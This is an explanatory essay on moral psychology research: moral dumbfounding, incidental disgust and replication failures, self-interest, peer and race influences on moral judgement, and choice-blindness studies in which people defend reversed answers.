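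This rate would be higher if it counted only the students who could have been dumbfounded. By the researchers' own rule, there were just 14 of them. Four of 14 is 29%, and even one of 14 is 7%, though neither percentage means much with so few people. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* add that the researchers did find someone who met their own criteria for being dumbfounded. The notes also object that the researchers left out the comparison with Heinz. The original prediction was that harmless offences would dumbfound people more often than Heinz's theft would, and a rate for the incest story alone cannot test that.

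The study also bears on Haidt's suggestion that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement. Students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the act, but disgust no longer predicted their judgements once the researchers accounted for whether the students thought the relationship would suffer.

### Risk as a reason

People can also accept that nobody was harmed and still object to the risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. The driver did wrong by endangering people, even though nobody was hurt.

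In the first experiment, 238 people read the cannibalism story and a milder version of the incest story, in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. People who saw a greater chance that the act could have caused harm tended to judge it more wrong. The correlation was .64 for the cousins and .42 for the cannibalism. A second experiment with 205 people found correlations of .61 and .57, but disgust correlated more strongly with judgements of wrongness, at .80 and .71. Since perceived risk of harm, disgust and judgements of wrongness all go together, these correlations cannot show which of them drives the others.

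In another experiment, Stanley and colleagues drew people's attention to harms that could have occurred, and this made their moral judgements more severe. So risk can affect the judgement once people think about it, but those who read the original story without the prompt may have been responding to something else.

Risk also does not explain why people would say they have no reason. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, 12 of the 21 students who condemned the act said it could have harmed the siblings emotionally. Learning that no harm occurred does not refute this, just as it would not excuse the drunk driver, but students mostly dropped such reasons too. So the risk explanation still needs something like the social pressure that Royzman and colleagues describe.

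The two sides also disagree about what should count as a reason. When students refused the juice that had contained the sterilised cockroach, the original researchers took this as a sign of dumbfounding, because the insect posed no risk of disease. Royzman and colleagues reply that drinking it would be unpleasant, which is a good reason to refuse. We would not call someone dumbfounded for refusing a mild electric shock for the same reason.

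### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

Seventeen years after the original report, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) published the first direct replication, *Searching for moral dumbfounding*. They repeated the interviews and then developed a computer version, in which participants judge the act and read prepared counterarguments. On the "critical slide" that follows, participants read that the behaviour harmed no one and are asked how there can be anything wrong with it. They can answer that there is nothing wrong, that it's wrong and they can give a valid reason, or "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers count those who choose the last answer as dumbfounded.

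By this measure, 20% and 16% of participants in the two final studies were dumbfounded. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted people who wrote only an unsupported declaration.

No interviewer was present, so dumbfounding does not depend on someone arguing with participants face to face. But participants still read on the slide that nobody was harmed, and they could take this as an instruction to leave harm out of their answers, as Royzman and colleagues' students did.

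In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues challenge Royzman's way of ruling people out. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend mentions that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees with this reason, but it had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a participant may agree that incest damages relationships without having condemned Julie and Mark on that basis.

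McHugh and colleagues therefore proposed two further tests. The first is whether the participant states the reason herself when asked to explain her judgment straight after the story. The second is whether she applies it elsewhere. If she condemns the siblings because they risk harm, she should also object to other activities that could harm the people who take part. The researchers asked about such activities in general, and about boxing and contact team sports. In a study with 111 participants, only one objected consistently.

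In the largest study, with 502 participants, 125 said on the critical slide that there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Yet 66 of the 125 had agreed with one of the reasons that Royzman and colleagues count, either by doubting that the act was harmless or by saying that norm-breaking is wrong in itself. Agreeing with such a reason clearly does not guarantee that a person judges by it. Only seven of the 125 had also stated the reason themselves, which McHugh and colleagues take as evidence that their rule is more accurate. But the low number is partly to be expected, because people who see nothing wrong with an act will seldom write down what is wrong with it. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule works for people who condemn the act.

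### One participant under four rules

The rate of dumbfounding depends heavily on the scoring rule. An imaginary participant, Anna, says that breaking a norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt, and she has no objection to boxing. She condemns Julie and Mark and writes, "They will never be normal siblings again." After the counterarguments, she chooses "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", then says she cannot believe that the relationship will be unaffected.

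The table shows how each rule would score Anna and how many of the 502 participants it counts as dumbfounded. Each rule after the first excludes some people from that count because they have a reason.

| Whom the rule excludes | Is Anna dumbfounded? | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of people left | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | 502 | 88 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Anyone who agrees with a harm or norm reason (Royzman and colleagues) | No | 84 | 9 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
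| Anyone who agrees with such a reason and also stated it | No | 294 | 52 | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| As above, but a harm reason counts only if the person also applies it elsewhere | Yes | 345 | 69 | 20.0% | 13.7% |

Another 50 participants wrote only unsupported declarations or circular reasons. Adding them to the 88 would raise the rate to 27.5%, so the same data can give a rate anywhere from under 2% to over a quarter. Reporting the rate as a share of the remaining participants makes Royzman and colleagues' rule look much less severe.

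The last rule seems too demanding. It adds 51 people to those left by the rule above it, and 17 of the 51 are dumbfounded. If the researchers applied their rules as they describe them, these 17 are like Anna. They mentioned harm when first asked for a reason and later doubted that the siblings would be unharmed, but in between they said they couldn't think of a reason. Royzman and colleagues observed the same pattern in students who thought they couldn't cite harm as a reason. The 17 count as dumbfounded only because they didn't object to boxing, contact sports and risky activities generally. But someone can think it wrong to risk a family relationship on a whim without thinking boxing is wrong. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

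The requirement that people state the reason themselves is more sensible, and it classifies about 10% of the sample as dumbfounded. It can still misclassify people in both directions. If Anna had written only "because they are brother and sister", this rule would count her as dumbfounded even if worries about the relationship had influenced her. If she had thought of those worries only while looking for something to write, the rule would wrongly classify her as having had a reason.

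### Other countries and busy minds

Participants in all these studies came mainly from Western countries. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the computer task in China, in India, and with a sample mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese sample had 165 students, 123 of whom saw only the cannibalism story. Most other participants saw four stories: incest, cannibalism, Heinz, and a trolley case like Frank's.

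The researchers found dumbfounding in all three samples, but the story that produced the most varied. It was cannibalism among the Chinese participants and the trolley case in the other two samples, whereas Western participants are usually most dumbfounded by incest. Rates can also differ within a country. *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt* describes a 2001 study in which American conservatives were dumbfounded more often than liberals when explaining their views on sexual morality. The difference was largest for homosexuality and much smaller for consensual incest.

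The trolley result casts doubt on the idea that dumbfounded people have no reason. Anyone who condemns the push can say that it kills a man. Participants who chose "I can't think of a reason" had probably thought of this but couldn't answer the argument that five people would otherwise die. If so, they meant only that they had no reason they could defend against the counterarguments. Some of the people who said the same about Julie and Mark may have meant this too.

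In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a larger, preregistered study with 1,686 participants, McHugh, McGann, Igou and Kinsella predicted that people under cognitive load, meaning extra mental work, would give fewer reasons and would more often be dumbfounded or change their judgement. The load reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding, but it did not lead people to change their judgements. Haidt and Björklund had mentioned a similar result from an unreported study of their own. For the incest story alone, the 2023 data did not show clearly whether load had an effect.

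People are more likely to say they have no reason for a moral judgement when they are busy, so that answer is a poor guide to what they know. This pattern suggests that people can keep a judgement without being able to produce a reason at that moment, and that some dumbfounded people do have reasons and would find them if they were less distracted.

### What a dumbfounded person may still know

Suppose Anna had said only, "It's wrong because it's incest." McHugh and colleagues (2017) treat such answers as circular and as a sign of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues treat them as statements of a moral rule. In their third study, 20 of the 53 students gave such answers, and these students were more likely than the others to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself.

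Anna's answer is probably right about what caused the judgement. Most people who condemn Julie and Mark would presumably not object if the two were unrelated friends, so being siblings is a factor in the judgement, and Anna has named it. She has not said why it should matter when the siblings are adults, consent and take precautions. McHugh and colleagues say that an answer like hers only states the content of an intuition and gives no reason for it. That is fair if the question is about justification. But someone who condemns an assault "because it hurt him" may be equally unable to say why hurting people is wrong, and no one would call her dumbfounded.

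Dumbfounding is therefore weaker evidence that moral judgments have hidden sources than people's difficulty in stating the doctrine of double effect, because a person who condemns Julie and Mark can usually cite the fact that they are siblings. She may still be wrong about how much each feature of the story influenced her, or about whether disgust or expected harm contributed. An interview about a single story cannot show whether she is wrong, because it does not vary the story's features.

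Haidt's argument also relies on a step he suggests, that if reasons produced a judgement, people who lost those reasons should give it up. People don't always do this, even with beliefs they first inferred from evidence. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people read cases suggesting that firefighters who take risks are either more or less successful. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but their beliefs barely changed. A moral judgement could likewise have begun with reasons that the person has since forgotten or abandoned.

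Or she may have learned the judgement from others without hearing the reasons. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a theoretical paper by McHugh and others, proposes that people learn to label taboo acts as wrong because everyone around them does, usually without discussion. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults.

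The reasons may also be hard to put into words. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people they knew in Madagascar expected incest to cause failed crops, capsized canoes and the deaths of children, but were stumped when asked why. The two anthropologists think incest seemed to these people to threaten kinship itself, and with it every rule they lived by. They suggest that American students may have been struggling with a similar thought. They drew this hypothesis from fieldwork and did not test it on the students. If it is right, a student who says "I can't explain it" has a reason she cannot express, and the interviewer would score her the same as someone who has none.

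## Do irrelevant influences change moral judgements without people noticing?

In the interviews about Julie and Mark, every participant was given the same story. In other experiments, researchers add something nobody would offer as a moral reason, such as a bad taste in the mouth, and check whether participants' moral judgements change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments with dirty desks, bitter drinks and hypnosis as strong evidence that moral judgements are at least somewhat unreliable.

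To show that an irrelevant influence works unnoticed, researchers have to establish both that it changes moral judgements and that people are unaware that it does. People can be unaware in several ways. Someone who judges a story after a bitter drink may not notice that she feels disgusted. She may notice the disgust but think the story caused it. Or she may know that the drink caused it and wrongly deny that it affected her judgement. Researchers have often measured only the influence and assumed that people were unaware of it, presumably because they thought nobody would knowingly let a drink decide a moral question.

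### Dan and the hypnotic word

In the best-known experiment on disgust, reported in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) selected people who were easy to hypnotise and told them under hypnosis that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a certain word. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. They were also told to forget all this until they heard a cue. The participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

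The researchers analysed the answers of the 45 people, out of 64, who could not remember the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the wrongness of the acts at an average of 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. The difference was 24 points for second cousins who have sex, but there was none for a man who eats his dead dog, perhaps because that story is already disgusting enough. In a second experiment, with 63 people, the average difference was smaller (73.4 with the word and 69.6 without it) and was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

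The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, tries to pick discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. People whose version of the story left out their word rated the wrongness of Dan's behaviour at 2.7, and people whose version included it rated it at 14.0. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob", and a third wrote, "I don't know [why it's wrong], it just is."

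If the hypnotic disgust produced these judgements, the first two explanations are clear cases of confabulation. But a rating of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong", and Wheatley and Haidt do not say how many people condemned Dan. A few readers found fault with an innocent man, but most probably didn't.

To test awareness, the researchers gave participants four minutes to write down everything they remembered from the hypnosis session. This only shows that people had forgotten where the disgust came from. They knew they felt it, since they rated how disgusting each act was, but the researchers didn't ask whether it had affected their moral ratings. One participant had noticed that the word "often" brought on "turmoil in my stomach". Another, who remembered the instruction, wrote that the word had affected the ratings anyway and that the next step was to "make up a reason to be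 disgusted". So knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it, and researchers cannot infer that people are unaware of an influence just because it works.

### How much of the disgust effect survives

Many researchers then tested other sources of disgust, including a foul smell, a greasy desk and a film scene set in a filthy toilet. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. A researcher would need roughly 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and most of these experiments had far fewer.

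The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments that found an effect were more likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.10. Hypnosis was included in a mixed group of methods with a very small average effect. Another experiment in that group trained people, without hypnosis, to feel disgust at the word "part", but their moral judgements did not change when the word appeared.

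Even the 0.11 may overestimate the effect of disgust itself. Someone who has to fill in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone who watches a drug addict dig through a toilet may disapprove of him. Either reaction could make the participant's next judgement harsher.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2015), who had run the greasy-desk experiment, objected in a reply titled *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin answered with *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The evidence in 2015 left some room for disagreement, because the overall effect was statistically significant and experiments using tastes and smells had found larger effects. For harmless acts like Dan's, the average effect was 0.21 across only 13 experiments.

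Later evidence has mostly gone against the effect, including for taste. In the original bitter-drink experiment, with 57 people, the drink made judgements harsher by more than one standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated it in 11 studies with 1,137 people, using the same six stories as Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. Participants found the bitter drink very disgusting, yet their average wrongness rating was 70.7, compared with 68.9 for people who drank water and 71.3 for people who drank fruit punch. One analysis found a significant difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust is unlikely to explain it, because people who drank fruit punch gave similar ratings to those who drank the bitter drink.

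Replications with other methods also failed. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, tested the related claim that washing one's hands after feeling disgusted makes judgements milder. They found no evidence for it, although their samples gave them a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* reports a failed replication of a Japanese study.

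People who are easily disgusted do tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 across studies with 72,443 participants. But this correlation reflects differences between people, so it does not show that a passing feeling of disgust changes anyone's verdict. Landy and Goodwin point out that people who are strict about others' behaviour may notice more dirt and bad manners, or that conservative politics may be linked to both disgust and harshness.

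So disgust from an unrelated source has at most a very small effect on moral judgement, and quite possibly none. Ghelfi and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Of the 933 whose answers could be coded, 42% had guessed at least part of the hypothesis, and one wrote of having "a bad taste in my mouth so I saw everyone as bad". Participants had already rated their drinks by then, which may have given the hypothesis away. Still, this participant reported an influence that the experiment could barely detect, if it existed at all, so people can mistakenly believe in an irrelevant influence as well as fail to notice one.

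### The librarian who waived the fine

Self-interest is a more familiar source of bias than disgust. *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) summarises three experiments in which people judged someone who broke a rule or cheated for money. They judged the offender much less harshly when they themselves gained from the offence than when only the offender did. This seemed to be because they liked the person who had benefited them and therefore thought better of his morals. When the researchers first gave people a reason to dislike him, the bias disappeared.

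One of these experiments took place in a university library in Poland. When students came to pay fines for overdue books, the librarian waived the fine for some, chosen at random, and collected it from the others. A few minutes after they left, a woman working with the researchers asked them to fill in a survey about university departments, which included questions about how honest, fair and proper the staff were. At about the same time, the researchers asked 44 other students to imagine one of the two situations and fill in the survey as they thought they would have in that situation.

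| | Librarian waived the fine | Librarian collected the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Students who experienced it (average moral rating out of 7) | 6.22 | 5.30 |
| Students who imagined it | 5.07 | 6.11 |

The students who imagined the situation expected to think less of a librarian who broke the rules in their favour, but students who had really escaped a fine thought more of her. Those who imagined it also did not foresee how much they would like her for it. Bocian and Wojciszke conclude that people are "absolutely unaware that self-interest distorts their moral judgments".

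This goes well beyond what they measured, because nobody asked the students who had escaped a fine whether that had affected their answers. Some might have said, "I'm probably being generous because she let me off." Failing to predict how you would react to a favour is different from failing to recognise your reaction once you have had it. The researchers suggest that people overlook their emotions in forecasts because they aren't feeling them at the time, but the students with real fines were feeling them.

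The missing question would have been a good test of introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's standard. The students who imagined the fine were in effect informed observers, and they guessed wrong. If the students who experienced the fine had reported its effect correctly, they would have done much better than the observers.

The size of the bias is also uncertain. Only 40 students experienced the library situation, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to experience or imagine it. Waiving a fine and collecting one are different acts, so a student could sincerely think leniency is fairer. The experiments on cheating are more persuasive because the offence stays the same and only the beneficiary changes.

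### Watching someone else trade money for pain

Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021), in *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, did ask the people whose behaviour they were trying to change. They studied participants' own choices rather than their verdicts about other people. In each of 48 trials, a participant chose between two options, one of which gave her more money but also gave a stranger in the next room more electric shocks. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end, so the shocks were real.

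Yu and colleagues describe each person's choices with a number between 0 and 1 that measures aversion to harming the stranger. If this number is h, the value of choosing the more harmful option is:

(1 − h) × extra money − h × extra shocks

A person is indifferent between the options when this equals zero, which happens when the extra money per shock is h / (1 − h). Someone with an h of 0.8 therefore wants £4 for each extra shock, and someone with an h of 0.2 wants 25p.

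After the first round of choices, each participant spent 50 trials learning to predict the choices of a peer, who was considerate (h = 0.8) for half of them and selfish (h = 0.2) for the other half. Then they made their own 48 choices again. Of the 68 people in the analysis, the 34 with a considerate peer moved from an average h of 0.44 to 0.52 and required 38% more money per shock. The 34 with a selfish peer moved from 0.50 to 0.41 and required 31% less. There was no group without a peer, but practice alone could not have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

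The researchers used a model of choices and response times, with separate weights for money and shocks, to see what had changed. People who had watched the considerate peer gave more weight to the shocks, and those who had watched the selfish peer gave more weight to the money. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how differently they had chosen after observing the peer.

Among people with a considerate peer, those who reported more change had changed the weight they gave to the shocks more. Among people with a selfish peer, the amount of change they reported was unrelated to how much either weight had changed. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling or unable to notice a bad influence because they want to think of themselves as moral.

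That explanation may be right, but the results don't fit it neatly. If people were hiding a bad influence from themselves, the group with the selfish peer should have reported less change. Instead, the two groups reported similar amounts of change and changed by similar amounts. In the selfish peer's group, reports of changing did not match who had changed, though with 34 people a weak match would be easy to miss. The evidence that the groups differed in how well reports tracked change also concerns only the weight on shocks. For the weight on money, which is what the selfish peer had altered, the researchers found no reliable difference.

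Even accurate answers to this question would not show that people had used introspection. The question was about how much their choices had changed, and someone could answer it by remembering that she used to refuse £2 a shock and now accepts it. It is also debatable whether a peer's example is an irrelevant influence, since a person who sees someone give up £4 to spare a stranger one shock might reasonably wonder whether she has been too selfish.

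### Tyrone Payton and Chip Ellsworth III

Race is a clearer case of an irrelevant influence, at least by people's own standards. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for the greater good. Of these, 87% said race should not matter, and 87% said the same about nationality.

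Another 88 students read a version of the footbridge story in which a man throws someone in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half of them, the victim was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, the victim was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to take Tyrone for a Black man and Chip for a white man. Participants said whether the act was justified and rated general principles, including the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

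Liberal students were more in favour of sacrificing one person for many when the victim was Chip, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second study, with 176 people and a story about an overcrowded lifeboat, showed the same pattern. In a third, 144 students judged a military attack that killed civilians as a side effect. Conservatives were more accepting of the attack when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans, and liberals showed no reliable difference. Uhlmann and colleagues conclude that people choose whichever principle supports the verdict they already favour.

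The evidence for this influence is only suggestive. In five studies, the researchers tested whether the victim's identity affected different groups differently. In four of them, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) was between .03 and .05. Results this close to the usual cutoff of .05 could easily fail to replicate. The researchers also averaged people's answers about the act with their answers about the principles, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was in the principles.

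They checked awareness more directly in the lifeboat study than in the other experiments. They asked the 80 members of the public who took part whether they would have answered differently if the victim's race had been different, and 92% said no. Many of them were probably right, because conservatives' answers had not reliably changed with race, and the average effect among liberals may have left many individuals unaffected. But liberals were about as likely as conservatives to say no, although only liberals as a group seemed to have responded to race. This is reasonable evidence that some people were unaware of the influence, or at least would not admit to it.

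The researchers gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other, to try to rule out that liberals knowingly treated the two victims differently, for instance because of past injustice. Liberals again seemed to respond to the race of the first victim, but then gave almost the same answers about the second. The correlation between the two sets of answers was .98, and every student said that race should not count. These results fit a sincere belief in treating the victims alike, but they also fit a wish to look consistent, since anyone who saw both versions could guess what the researchers were interested in.

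### Where both claims hold

The table sets the evidence for each influence beside the way researchers checked for awareness.

| Influence | Does it change judgements or choices? | How did researchers check for awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust from an unrelated source | Very little, if at all | Wheatley and Haidt tested memory for the hypnotic instruction, not awareness of its effect |
| Benefit to the person judging | Probably, though the library study was small | Bocian and Wojciszke asked other people to forecast their reactions |
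| A peer's choices | Yes, in both directions | Yu and colleagues asked participants how much they had changed |
| Race of the victim | Possibly, among liberals | Uhlmann and colleagues asked some participants whether race would have changed their answers |

Of the four influences, peer influence has the strongest support, but people were at least partly aware of it. Participants in the lifeboat study most clearly denied being influenced by race, but the evidence that race had any effect on them is modest. No one has yet asked the people who benefited whether self-interest affected their judgements, so their unawareness is still an assumption. The disgust experiments now offer the least support for hidden influences, although philosophers and psychologists have cited them most often as proof.

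## Do people notice when their own moral answers have been reversed?

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people even know their own moral verdicts. They secretly reversed some of people's answers to a moral survey and then asked them to explain the answers. Psychologists call the failure to report such a swap choice blindness, and people who show it often go on to defend the swapped answer.

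### The clipboard

The researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Each rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), with 5 as the neutral point. About half the participants rated general principles, such as "Even if an action might harm the innocent, it can still be morally permissible". The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

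The statements filled two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper showed some of the original statements and hid reversed versions underneath. When a participant folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When she turned back to the first page after finishing the second, her ratings were unchanged, but some of the statements beside them now had the opposite meaning. If she had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance, she now appeared to have given a 9 to permitting it.

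The experimenter asked the participant to read three of the statements aloud and discuss her ratings. Two of these statements had been reversed. To make sure she understood what each rating implied, the experimenter summed it up in a question, such as whether she did agree that surveillance should be permitted.

The researchers counted a reversal as corrected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it or said afterwards, even after seeing how the trick worked, that the statement had felt wrong. They left out ratings of 5 because these are neutral whether or not the statement is reversed.

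Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Hardly anyone suspected a trick. Those who noticed a problem usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The correction rate was similar for principles (44%) and news issues (50%), and people who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than others. People with more extreme ratings did better, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

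Some of the reversed statements were not exact opposites of the originals. One original called it deplorable to harbour immigrants due for deportation, and the reversed version called it commendable. Someone who thinks it is neither could correctly give both versions a low rating. This probably explains little of the result, because correction rates did not differ between the individual statements.

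The researchers also checked which view people had argued for. They gave three raters transcripts of the explanations, with the experimenters' words and any explicit mention of the rating's direction removed. Without knowing the original answers, the raters placed each explanation on the 9-point scale according to the view it supported. When participants had accepted a reversal, the raters' scores correlated .71 with the reversed rating. When the researchers had not changed the answer, the scores correlated .59 with the actual rating. So people's arguments fitted the reversed answers at least as well as other arguments fitted real ones. Fifty-three percent of participants gave at least one argument that all three raters judged to support the opposite of their original answer.

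Hall and colleagues think that these after-the-fact arguments fit Haidt's social intuitionist model, but they also object that if people had gut feelings about these questions, the reversed statements "truly ought to have *felt* wrong". This objection is fair for general statements about surveillance or harm, but it may apply less to a vivid case like Frank's push, where the feeling is probably stronger.

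### Keeping the false answer

The people in the park learned about the trick within minutes, so the survey could not show whether it had a lasting effect. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues kept the trick secret for a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a line from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of their answers with them, including two that the tablet had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only confirmed their answers, while the other half also explained them. Participants could change any answer, and they corrected about half of the reversals.

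They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after a week. The table shows how many of these later ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original rating. Each cell gives the figure for the first experiment, followed by the figure for the second.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Answer left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |
| Answer reversed, participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
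| Answer reversed, participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |

The bottom row probably exaggerates the effect of the trick. Participants had been less confident about the answers whose reversal they accepted, so they might have wavered more on those anyway. It is fairer to compare all the reversed answers with all those left alone, because the tablet reversed answers at random. On this comparison, the trick moved opinions by 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

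Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that defending a false answer strengthens its effect. A week after accepting a reversal, people who had explained the answer were about 20 points from their original position, compared with about 10 for those who had only confirmed it. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the reversals, so the ones they accepted may have involved weaker opinions. When the researchers included the corrected reversals, explaining made no significant difference in either experiment, although the differences were in the same direction. That test is less sensitive, because corrected reversals had little effect for explaining to strengthen. Defending a false answer probably does strengthen its effect, but this is less certain than the effect of the reversal itself.

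People sometimes accept reversals even on questions they are likely to care about. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, tried the method on religious attitudes, including belief in life after death. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified reversals of their own answers. Their religious attitudes then moved in the direction of the reversal by more than one standard deviation. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the changes. The studies of moral, political and religious answers share several authors, so more results from other groups would be useful.

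### Mistaken or persuaded?

Suppose Lena gave a 7 to forbidding surveillance and is now arguing that the government should permit it. She is wrong about what she answered a few minutes ago, but she may not be wrong about what she thinks now. She may still oppose surveillance and be defending the opposite view because she trusts the paper in front of her. Or seeing the reversed answer may have changed her mind, in which case she is right about her present opinion and wrong only in thinking that she held it all along.

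The lasting shifts suggest that some people do change their minds. If participants had only been confused about their opinions, they should have returned to them when given a blank questionnaire, but many did not. Others were back on their original side after a week, either because they had only been confused or because the change had worn off.

Strandberg and colleagues combine the two readings. On their account, Lena first forms a false belief about her earlier answer, then infers from it what her opinion must be, and her opinion shifts to match. They don't consider this inference irrational, since a person's own completed survey is normally good evidence of what she thinks.

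### Noticing and saying nothing

Lena may also have noticed the reversal and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments designed to detect this. In the first, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a competition. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces in black and white. In 8 of the 30 rounds, the computer then displayed the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

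Participants reported 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces at the time. Their pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, whether or not they reported the swap. They later picked out 83% of the swapped photographs they had not reported, but only 29% of the faces.

Ten people never mentioned a swap during the first experiment. Nine of them said afterwards they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. If they remembered this correctly, they weren't confabulating, because they knew they had not made the choice they were explaining. People who reported only some of the swaps often said they had thought they'd pressed the wrong key. One finally told the experimenter, "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image."

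Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't report. Most of the evidence for this comes from the photographs. The memory test probably missed some of the swaps people had noticed, since they picked out only 53% of the faces whose swaps they had reported at the time.

The pupil measurements would be weaker evidence on their own. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The results also varied when people neither reported a swap nor picked it out later. Their pupils reliably widened for faces but not for photographs, although only 16 trials with photographs were usable.

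Unlike the moral survey, these experiments asked participants to judge pictures rather than moral statements, used no sleight of hand, and gave participants eight chances to become suspicious instead of two. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer, but someone looking at her own marks on paper has little to blame except her memory. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks, though they see no reason why only people at computers would notice a switch without saying so.

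Hall and colleagues also checked whether participants had noticed reversals without saying so, by giving them several chances to admit it. Even after seeing how the slip of paper worked, participants claimed to have sensed a problem with only about a tenth of the reversed principles and almost none of the reversed news issues. This suggests that silent noticing was less common in the park than in the photograph experiment. But Hall and colleagues didn't test whether people could remember their original ratings, so we don't know how common it really was.

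Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the researcher. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted an experiment on faces with a fake error message. An actor posing as a researcher then dealt with it either confidently or incompetently. After the confident performance, 11% of participants reported the next swap, compared with 44% after the incompetent one. The difference was no longer significant by the last swap. In two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, participants also reported the first swap more often when the researchers seemed less competent.

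In those two experiments, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened. So they may have become more willing to report swaps without becoming better at noticing them. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces an uncertain sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. If so, there may be no sharp line between noticing and not noticing. Lena, for example, might have a faint doubt about her answer but decide that the paper is more likely to be right than she is.

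### How much ratings drift without a trick

People might also accept reversals because their moral ratings were never very stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured stability by asking 288 people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, including a footbridge case, sacrificing one person would save five, and participants rated on a 7-point scale whether the character should do it.

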